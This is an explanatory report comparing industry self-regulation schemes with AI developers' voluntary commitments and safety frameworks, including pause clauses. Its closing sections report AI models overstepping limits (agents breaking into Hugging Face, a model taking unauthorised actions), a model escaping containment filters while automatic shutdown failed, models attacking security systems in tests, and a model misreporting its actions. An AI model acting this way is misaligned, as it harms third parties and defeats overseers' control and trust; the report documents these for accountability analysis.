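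Lenox calls this explanation speculative, and the programmes differed in other ways. Nash notes, for example, that the textile association let members choose whether to adopt its code. About a third did, and they tended to supply clothing companies that had their own codes. The comparison also concerns who joined, so it can't show whether the threat of expulsion made members improve.

How much expulsion hurts a company depends on what membership is worth to it. An expelled chemical manufacturer could keep selling to the same customers, but an expelled chemical distributor risked losing its contracts with manufacturers. According to Gunningham, expelling a utility from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would have invited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to "throw the book" at the utility.

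The best evidence on whether outside enforcement makes industry codes binding comes from the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body, had a poor opinion of the plant that barely changed, but the company took it seriously only after the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered a shutdown. The order also made the plant's problems public, so embarrassment may partly explain why the company responded.

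Members of Responsible Care were more consistent in what they demanded of their distributors than in what they did in their own plants. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation" and suggests that codes may be most effective when large companies enforce them on their trading partners. Dow Chemical, for instance, audited new customers before it would supply them with hazardous material.

But Nash had no data on whether distributors became safer. Gunningham also points out that nothing obliges the large companies to use this power. When competition is fierce, a manufacturer may keep a cheap but careless supplier unless it is confident that its competitors would drop that supplier too.

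Factories in Bangladesh had similar repair rates whether or not unions could take the brands to arbitration, so giving outsiders more power to enforce a pledge doesn't always bring visibly better results.

### Shared harm and control of the text

When one company's accident can hurt the whole industry, each company has a reason to want the others policed. A nuclear operator told Rees that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations needed to watch the other utilities "so they don't ruin it for me and everybody else". But the shared harm gives a company much less reason to be careful itself, so it explains why utilities created a powerful institute better than why individual utilities obeyed it.

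No case shows what happens when only the number of members changes. Gunningham contrasts the few large nuclear operators with the chemical industry, which had many small and medium-sized firms. Some of these firms had no public image to protect, and others were too close to failure to sacrifice profit for the industry's future. The American chemical association examined INPO's methods in some detail but took no steps to adopt them. Membership may therefore matter mainly because it affects which sanctions an industry will accept.

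Fear of a shared disaster can also fade. By 1994 Gunningham had the impression that chemical companies were losing their commitment to Responsible Care as memories of Bhopal receded and a recession cut their profits.

The tobacco companies were few and shared a threat, but the threat was evidence that their product killed people. A company that published such evidence would have hurt all the others, so they had a shared reason to stay silent.

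The evidence is weakest on whether it matters who controls a pledge's text. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance loosened its guidance and then closed when its members no longer wanted it. In Chile, the FSC certification scheme, which timber companies can't rewrite alone, reduced forest clearance more than the industry-backed scheme did, but its standards may also have been stricter. But utilities help write INPO's criteria, and their nuclear plants still improved.

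Companies can leave a code even if they can't change its text, and every code needs revision sometimes. In an article for the Tuck School of Business, Andrew King lists forums for discussing and creating new rules among the features of effective programmes. If control of the text matters, it is probably because someone with different interests has to agree to any change.

### Three explanations

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. Members of Responsible Care did not cut pollution faster than other companies, as they should have if peer pressure, new norms and the exchange of good practice were enough. King and Lenox suggested that "informed outsiders" may need to impose sanctions. Outsiders are less likely to be lenient or to use a penalty to hurt a competitor, but they need enough information to judge a company's conduct. Regulators,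 independent certifiers, campaign groups and journalists could play this role. King and Lenox present this as a hypothesis because they studied thousands of firms but only one case of self-regulation.

Rees emphasises a shared professional morality, in which people in the industry hold themselves and one another to common standards of good work. According to Gunningham, Brian Wastle, a vice-president of the Canadian chemical association, similarly described Responsible Care as an ethical commitment driven by "peer pressure, pride and employee motivation". Rees also acknowledges the government's role. King and Lenox credit him with calling the Nuclear Regulatory Commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

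Other scholars give the state a larger role. Gunningham and Rees (1997) argue that regulatory theorists dismissed self-regulation too early, and examine industrial morality alongside external pressure and the roles of the state and third parties. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies regulate themselves better when a government can respond to failure with increasingly severe measures. They say agencies can be less coercive when companies believe they have severe penalties available.

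Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, turned this idea into a detailed proposal, which Ayres and Braithwaite later developed:

1. The government requires each company to write safety rules that suit its own operations.
2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak, and citizens' groups can comment.
3. The company's own compliance group enforces the rules, and the government checks that the group is independent and tough enough.
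4. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. Failing to do so is a crime.
5. The government can prosecute the company for breaking its own rules.

In co-regulation, an industry association usually writes a code for all its members and the government oversees it. Under one such code, Australian supermarkets gave customers a product free if the checkout charged the wrong price. Enforced self-regulation instead produces separate rules for each company, and since the law requires them, they are no longer pledges.

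Ayres and Braithwaite found no scheme that combined every part of the proposal, but American coal mining came close to some of it. Mine owners could write their own roof-support plans, and a federal agency approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the company's approved plan.

The proposal is attractive partly because industry can afford more inspections than governments usually pay for. In 1968 the American association of securities dealers inspected 45% of its members. The following year the federal regulator inspected only 5.5% of the dealers outside the association.

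Ayres and Braithwaite also acknowledge serious weaknesses. Companies may write loopholes into their rules, small firms can't afford a compliance group, and managers can pressure the groups that do exist. For these reasons, they propose that governments keep some inspectors of their own.

### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations overlap, but in their simplest forms they imply different results in some situations:

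| Situation | Explicit sanctions | Shared morality | State power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies encourage one another, but nobody punishes a breach | No improvement | Improvement | Little improvement unless the government threatens to act | Responsible Care: no cut in pollution, but probably fewer accidents |
| Colleagues criticise a company for years | It resists | It reforms | It resists until the regulator acts | Peach Bottom: the company resisted until the regulator acted |
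| Buyers punish a breach, but the government does little | Improvement | Improvement only if companies come to share the buyers' standards | Little improvement | FSC in Chile: companies cleared less natural forest |

The pollution result and Peach Bottom are evidence against relying on morality alone. The fall in accidents under Responsible Care fits Rees's account better, but self-interest could also explain it.

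The Peach Bottom case doesn't show whether sanctions work without state power, because the regulator imposed the sanction. The Chilean case is more useful, since the pressure came mainly from campaigners and foreign buyers. Even there, companies may have wanted to influence the forest law that was before parliament.

In Short and Toffel's study, companies kept their promises more often under close watch but less often after explicit threats. This counts against the simplest version of the sanctions view, in which a more explicit threat always works better, and fits Ayres and Braithwaite's advice that regulators keep severe penalties available without openly threatening to use them. However, regulators may have threatened the companies they trusted least, which would produce the same pattern.

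Overall, explicit sanctions best explain whether companies keep expensive promises, as long as buyers and arbitrators count as possible enforcers along with the state. Morality may explain why some companies do more than any sanction requires, as when Exelon lent an expert to a competitor's struggling nuclear plant.

### What a few famous cases can show

Six features, each present or absent, can combine in 64 ways, but the table has only nine rows. INPO had nearly all the features, so we can't tell from its success which ones it needed. The features also tend to occur together, because an industry frightened enough to accept inspections is more likely to accept penalties too. Members of such an industry might have become more careful without either.

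These cases are also famous, often because they went unusually well or badly. Gunningham cites a 1988 count of at least 500 self-regulatory arrangements in Australia alone, and no one has carefully studied most such schemes. He judges that the large majority of documented cases were mostly a sham. Bowen (2019) similarly reports mounting evidence that industry-led schemes too often fail to solve the problems they were meant to address. Neither judgement shows how the undocumented schemes turned out.

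Researchers also measured pollution, reactor shutdowns, forest clearance and factory repairs, which have no common scale, so nobody can say whether INPO achieved more than the FSC. King and Lenox add that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few have to publish such detailed data. Public data also makes it easier for campaigners to pressure a company, so codes may work less well in industries that researchers can't study. In the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King says researchers "don't know enough about how self-regulation is sustained".

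The evidence gives little reason to expect a company to keep a costly promise unless someone outside its industry association can discover a breach and make the company lose more than it saved by it. Even these conditions may not be enough. Forest Stewardship Council auditors can withdraw a certificate, but researchers found no detectable effect of certification on deforestation in Mexico.

INPO has always had a regulator behind it that could close a plant. Its record therefore does not support the more hopeful lesson people often draw from it, that companies will police themselves well if they all fear the same disaster. The whole industry feared another Three Mile Island in 1987, but operators at Peach Bottom still slept on duty.

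## Have AI developers kept the commitments they made to governments?

AI developers have kept many of the less demanding promises they made to governments, such as reporting what their models can do. Most have published no evidence that they kept the more demanding ones, such as protecting models from theft. Starting in 2023, 16 companies made a set of eight commitments to the White House. In May 2024, 16 companies, many of them the same, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul. Neither pledge included a penalty for breaking it.

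### What companies promised the White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised:

1. to "red-team" their models, meaning that company staff and outsiders attack them to find dangers, such as help with making biological weapons
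2. to share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws
5. to help people recognise AI-generated audio and images, for example with watermarks
6. to report publicly on what their models can do, their limitations and their proper uses
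7. to research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
8. to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as detecting cancer early.

The White House set out the companies' commitments in three pages that left many details unspecified. The companies promised to red-team their models and protect children, but didn't specify how thorough the testing would be or what they would protect children from. No one was assigned to check whether they complied, and only the sixth commitment required them to publish anything. The companies intended to follow the pledge only until regulations covered the same issues.

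The White House commitments of July applied to models more powerful than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, so the commitments also covered new models from less advanced developers.

### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed assessment. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the pledge's own words, and scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. A company earned a point for an indicator if its published documents showed it had done what it promised.

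Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. They used documents that companies had released by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports.

The average score was 53%, although different versions of the paper give figures from 52% to 54%.

| Company | Share of indicators met |
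|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon and Meta | 66.7% each |
| Nine other companies | 36.7% to 53.3% |
| Apple | 13.3% |

Companies scored highest on identifying AI-generated content, with an average of 92%. That average is inflated because companies that make no audio or image models mostly got the points automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

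The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half the companies scored zero.

### Why the scores measure disclosure as much as conduct

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company kept a promise, but the company may have kept it without publishing any. This limitation matters most for the security of model weights. A company with a good system for catching disloyal employees has reason not to describe it, and some signatories have few weights to protect because they largely don't develop models. Wang and colleagues reply that at least one company had published evidence on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably say more without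 helping thieves. Their reply is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but it doesn't show that the companies' security was poor.

The scores can also make companies look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave a company credit for a helpful step even if it was also doing something that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

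Similarly, a company could earn a point for red-teaming without showing that it had tested its models carefully. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests in a week, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*.

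The companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed in September scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better. But a difference in openness could produce the same gap even if both groups behaved equally well. If each group kept 80% of its promises, and the early signatories published evidence for 86% of the promises they kept while the later ones did so for only 56%, the first group would score 69% (0.80 × 0.86) and the second 45% (0.80 × 0.56).

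Six of the seven early signatories, and none of the later ones, belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes technical reports partly to help companies meet such commitments. The seventh early signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the later group's average. One company is weak evidence, but it suggests that the early group scored well because it contained large developers with the staff to document their work.

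The study also can't show whether signing changed what any company did. It has no scores from before the pledge, and the researchers searched for actions dating back to the beginning of 2023, about six months before anyone signed. A company could therefore earn points for things it was already doing.

### What the Seoul commitments added

The Seoul signatories promised something much easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework, a policy that names severe risks and explains how the company will control them, before the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy from an archive of AI policy documents, signatories would:

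- assess the risks of their most advanced models, including before releasing them
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable
- explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't do so.

The last of these is a pause clause, which would be very expensive for a company to act on. But the companies choose the thresholds themselves and consult governments only "as appropriate". They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets, and they may change their approach if they publicly explain why.

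The commitments also cover only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen behind its competitors could argue that it had nothing to assess. That seems a poor excuse for not publishing a framework, since every signatory had promised one.

### Who published a safety framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the original signatories, already had detailed frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax later joined the pledge.

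| Date of METR's count | Signatories | Published frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 16 | 3 |
| March 2025 | 20 | 12, including a draft from xAI |
| December 2025 | 20 | 12 |

METR (2025) made its March count a few weeks after the French summit, so at most 12 of the 20 signatories met the deadline, and at most 11 met it with a finished document. The nine newcomers were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia and xAI.

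METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists the same 12 companies. The deadline may have led companies that already meant to publish a policy to do so sooner, but no other signatory published one in the following ten months.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing rules without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but that some signatories elsewhere had not either. Mistral is French, Inflection is American, and the Technology Innovation Institute is in the United Arab Emirates.

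Inflection's silence is particularly awkward because its co-founder Reid Hoffman had said he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. The UK government quoted him in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), its press release announcing the pledge.

Counting documents also overstates how well companies kept the pledge. By METR's tally, only six of the 12 frameworks contained conditions for halting both the development and the release of a model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that the wording is often so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has followed its framework.

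Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a framework, so a higher count of published frameworks in late 2026 would be weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google published its framework on time, but critics accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests. Google called the March 2025 release experimental and published a model card about three weeks later.

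In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outsiders, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had tested the model.

Google and its critics both had a case. People were already using the model when the model card appeared, so they had decided to use it without seeing the test results. But the Seoul signatories had promised public transparency without saying how soon after a release they would provide it. They also hadn't named anyone to settle such disagreements, so Google was criticized, but no one ruled on whether it had kept its commitment.

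### Which promises companies kept, and why

The results for individual indicators give some idea of why companies kept some promises to the White House and not others. The last two columns are rough judgements because nobody has measured what each promise costs.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 | Costly? | Easy to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 | No | Yes |
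| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 | No | Yes |
| Share information with other companies | 9 | Somewhat | No |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 | Somewhat | No |
| Red-team for every risk named in the pledge | 2 | Yes | Partly |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 | Yes | No |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 | No | No |

How burdensome a commitment is seems to explain the most about whether companies kept it. Reporting what a model can do also advertises it. All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same consortium, run by a US government institute. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that the companies used the consortium to share non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing such information, because they had agreed to let government experts examine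 their models.

Making a commitment easy to check is not enough on its own to ensure that companies keep it. A reward scheme for outsiders who find flaws has to be public, so a score of zero on that commitment is stronger evidence of a broken promise than a zero on the commitment about model weights, yet half the companies scored zero. Anyone could also see which Seoul signatories had published no framework, but eight of the 20 still hadn't published the one they promised. They had little to lose, much like the companies that quietly dropped their climate targets.

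Some promises, such as guarding against insiders, are expensive to keep and hard to check. For these, the scores don't show whether a company did nothing because of the expense or did the work without disclosing it.

Vague wording mainly let companies keep their promises with little effort. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer in 2024 that most companies were technically meeting most of their White House commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders who found flaws, but excluded "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought these schemes still arguably complied, because the promise was so loosely worded.

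A vague commitment can also lower a company's score. Helping citizens understand AI need not be expensive, yet no company earned the point for it, possibly because nobody had specified what would count.

### From Biden's commitments to Trump's accord

The White House commitments outlasted the administration that negotiated them, at least on paper. Donald Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI after returning to office in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the companies' pledge. Eight days after the inauguration, Amazon wrote in reply to questions from the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, that it was still investing in safety "in line with those commitments" (Schrantz, 2025). Biden's White House had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities, but Trump probably had less interest in enforcing a pledge he hadn't negotiated.

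Trump obtained his own pledge on 29 September 2026, after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed the 2023 pledge, did not. The signatories promised stronger internal controls, independent audits and a board committee to review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

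The accord had no dates at first. In December the six companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- **By 31 December 2026:** set up an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

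These promises are much easier to test than those of 2023, and most of them require little of the companies. By January, outsiders should be able to check whether each company has hired an auditor. But the companies have set no date for the auditors to finish their work, and the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care suggests that audits achieve little if companies face no consequences for poor results.

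Developers have continued to sign new pledges. LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible development that followed a meeting with King Charles. A company can also cite a new pledge as evidence that it kept an old one. When the Brennan Center asked Google in January 2025 how it had kept its White House promise to share information about risks, Google listed signing the Seoul commitments as one of its actions.

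## Have AI developers kept to their own safety frameworks?

Leading AI developers have followed parts of their safety frameworks, but they have weakened the promise that would be most expensive to keep, which was to stop if safeguards were not ready. OpenAI and Anthropic still paused some of their most valuable work in 2026, and their frameworks seem to have required only a small part of these pauses.

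### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It had four main parts:

1. **Capability thresholds.** Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model reached ASL-3, for example, if it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with what people could do without it.
2. **Tests.** Anthropic would look for early signs of dangerous abilities every three months, and whenever a model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method.
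3. **Required safeguards.** Each level came with security measures to protect the model from thieves, and with conditions for releasing it.
4. **A pause clause.** If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

Anthropic wanted the tests to raise an alarm while a model still had at most one-sixth of the effective compute of a dangerous one. If a model would become dangerous at 60 units, for example, the alarm should sound by 10. If the model passes a test at 9 units, the next test comes at 36, which is still well short of 60.

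A framework can make a company hurry to get its safeguards ready, even if the company never pauses. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to someone making chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic kept its promise, but it had relaxed the ASL-3 security standard eight days earlier. The revised standard no longer required Anthropic to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights.

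Anthropic could do this because changes to the policy needed approval from its board, but not from anyone outside the company.

### How the pause clauses changed

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all made their promises depend more on what their competitors do.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later wording | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In 2023, only models rated "high" risk or lower after safeguards "can be developed further" | From April 2025, "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The rival would already have made the world more dangerous, so OpenAI's own safeguards would prevent less harm |
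| Google DeepMind | In 2024, to put a model on hold or add other protections if it neared a threshold before safeguards were ready | From February 2025, adopting the safeguards "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" | Safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers use them |
| Anthropic | In 2023, to pause or delay whenever its safeguards fell behind | From February 2026, to delay if it believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | A pause by the careful developers alone could make the world less safe |

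OpenAI attached conditions to its new clause. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI had announced the adjustment, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the other conditions.

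Anthropic made the largest change to its framework. According to the research institute GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. Anthropic promised to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provision for outside review, and put its commitments about competitors in an appendix.

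PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result "could result in a world that is less safe". The argument has some force, since a careful developer that stops may let a careless one take the lead. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. From October 2024 it had also reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without them, so readers of the full policy had some warning.

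In its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing any model that posed a "critical" risk it could not reduce. This promise depended on competitors from the start, because a model counted as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A model no more dangerous than a rival's might not have qualified. By mid-2026, reviewers included Meta among the companies that had weakened or dropped their pause promises.

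Anthropic has been revising its policy more often. Dates from Anthropic and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) show four versions in the policy's first 20 months, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision can be reasonable because models change quickly, and Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up copy showing its changes. But a company that can rewrite a promise within weeks has little need to break it, so counting broken promises will make developers' records look better than they are.

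### The Summer 2026 safety index

The most detailed comparison of developers' safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 indicators in six areas. It used public documents and a survey, which five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades.

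| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Preparing for existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. They called this a "moving goalpost". They also criticised frameworks for lacking numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. For example, OpenAI's leaders could override its safety advisory group, and reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without its executives' agreement.

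The institute campaigns on AI risk, which may affect its judgement. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download, because their customers decide which safety controls to add.

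These objections matter more for the grades than for the finding about pause promises. Whether a company deserves a C or a D is a matter of opinion, and a panel of industry engineers would probably have given higher grades. But anyone can check the finding about pause promises by comparing the old and new versions of a framework, and the wording became more conditional for the three companies in the earlier table.

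The companies that weakened their own promises have also supported a pause in principle. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The institute points out that this support depended on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that each could verify. Nobody had defined what would trigger or end a pause. In June, Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

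### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

A promise about resources should be easier to test than a promise to pause, because the test does not depend on a dangerous model appearing. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Jeremy Kahn of the magazine *Fortune* then reported, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

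OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its other research, and because the four years had not ended, it could in theory still have provided the promised amount. But it had not set a yearly minimum or published what the team received, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders disclosed it. This is probably the clearest case of a frontier AI developer failing to keep a numerical commitment.

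The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by then, it would have owed 20,000 to the work, which would be only 2% of the total if it later had a million. A company that expects to grow quickly can promise a large share of what it has today with little effect on its future plans.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

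In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then resumed this work piece by piece under stricter controls.

OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "Critical" threshold in its framework. A model at that threshold can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

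On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed wider delays in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring a model used roughly 20% as much computing power as running it.

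OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited hacking requests that people had disguised to get past its safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave the models very hard tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests with its usual safeguards off, and Astra in none.

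On 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model found a gap in the filters that were supposed to keep it offline and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it.

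In August OpenAI had written that it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert as false within 30 minutes. A month after publishing that standard, the company missed it by about two hours, assuming this alert counted as serious. OpenAI disclosed the failure itself.

The company then suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it could confirm that its fixes worked and do more adversarial testing. On 28 September it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). Tests had found that it could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done (IANS, *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests*, 2026).

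### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer of 2026 after two incidents, including one in which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

In November Anthropic announced another delay, this time without an incident to explain it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted the time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei also listed pausing model launches among the company's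 voluntary steps.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The company would extend the release delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic would lose less ground if competitors slowed down too, as OpenAI had done that autumn. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have expected serious harm, though other news about the company may have affected the price.

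Outsiders also don't know what Anthropic would have done otherwise. When StanislavKrym (2026) shared the passage in the forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the company might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the next stage of work. Another replied that a fake pause announced so publicly would probably provoke a whistleblower. The staff transfers make a pure publicity exercise less likely, but only someone who had seen Anthropic's earlier training schedule could say how long the real delay was.

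### Did any pledge require these pauses?

OpenAI's framework required some of the restraint on Astra. Under the 2025 version, a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development as well as before release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework. The other pauses look more voluntary.

| Act in 2026 | What prompted it | Did a pledge require it? |
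|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses work on Astra that lacks stricter security | Astra might be Critical | Yes |
| OpenAI stops some training for two weeks and holds back its largest run | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's abilities | Partly |
| Anthropic stops some training for several weeks | Two incidents | Apparently not |
| OpenAI suspends work on its most capable models in September | A model's escape | Apparently not |
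| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in safety tests | Apparently not |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks | A higher standard it had just set itself | Apparently not |

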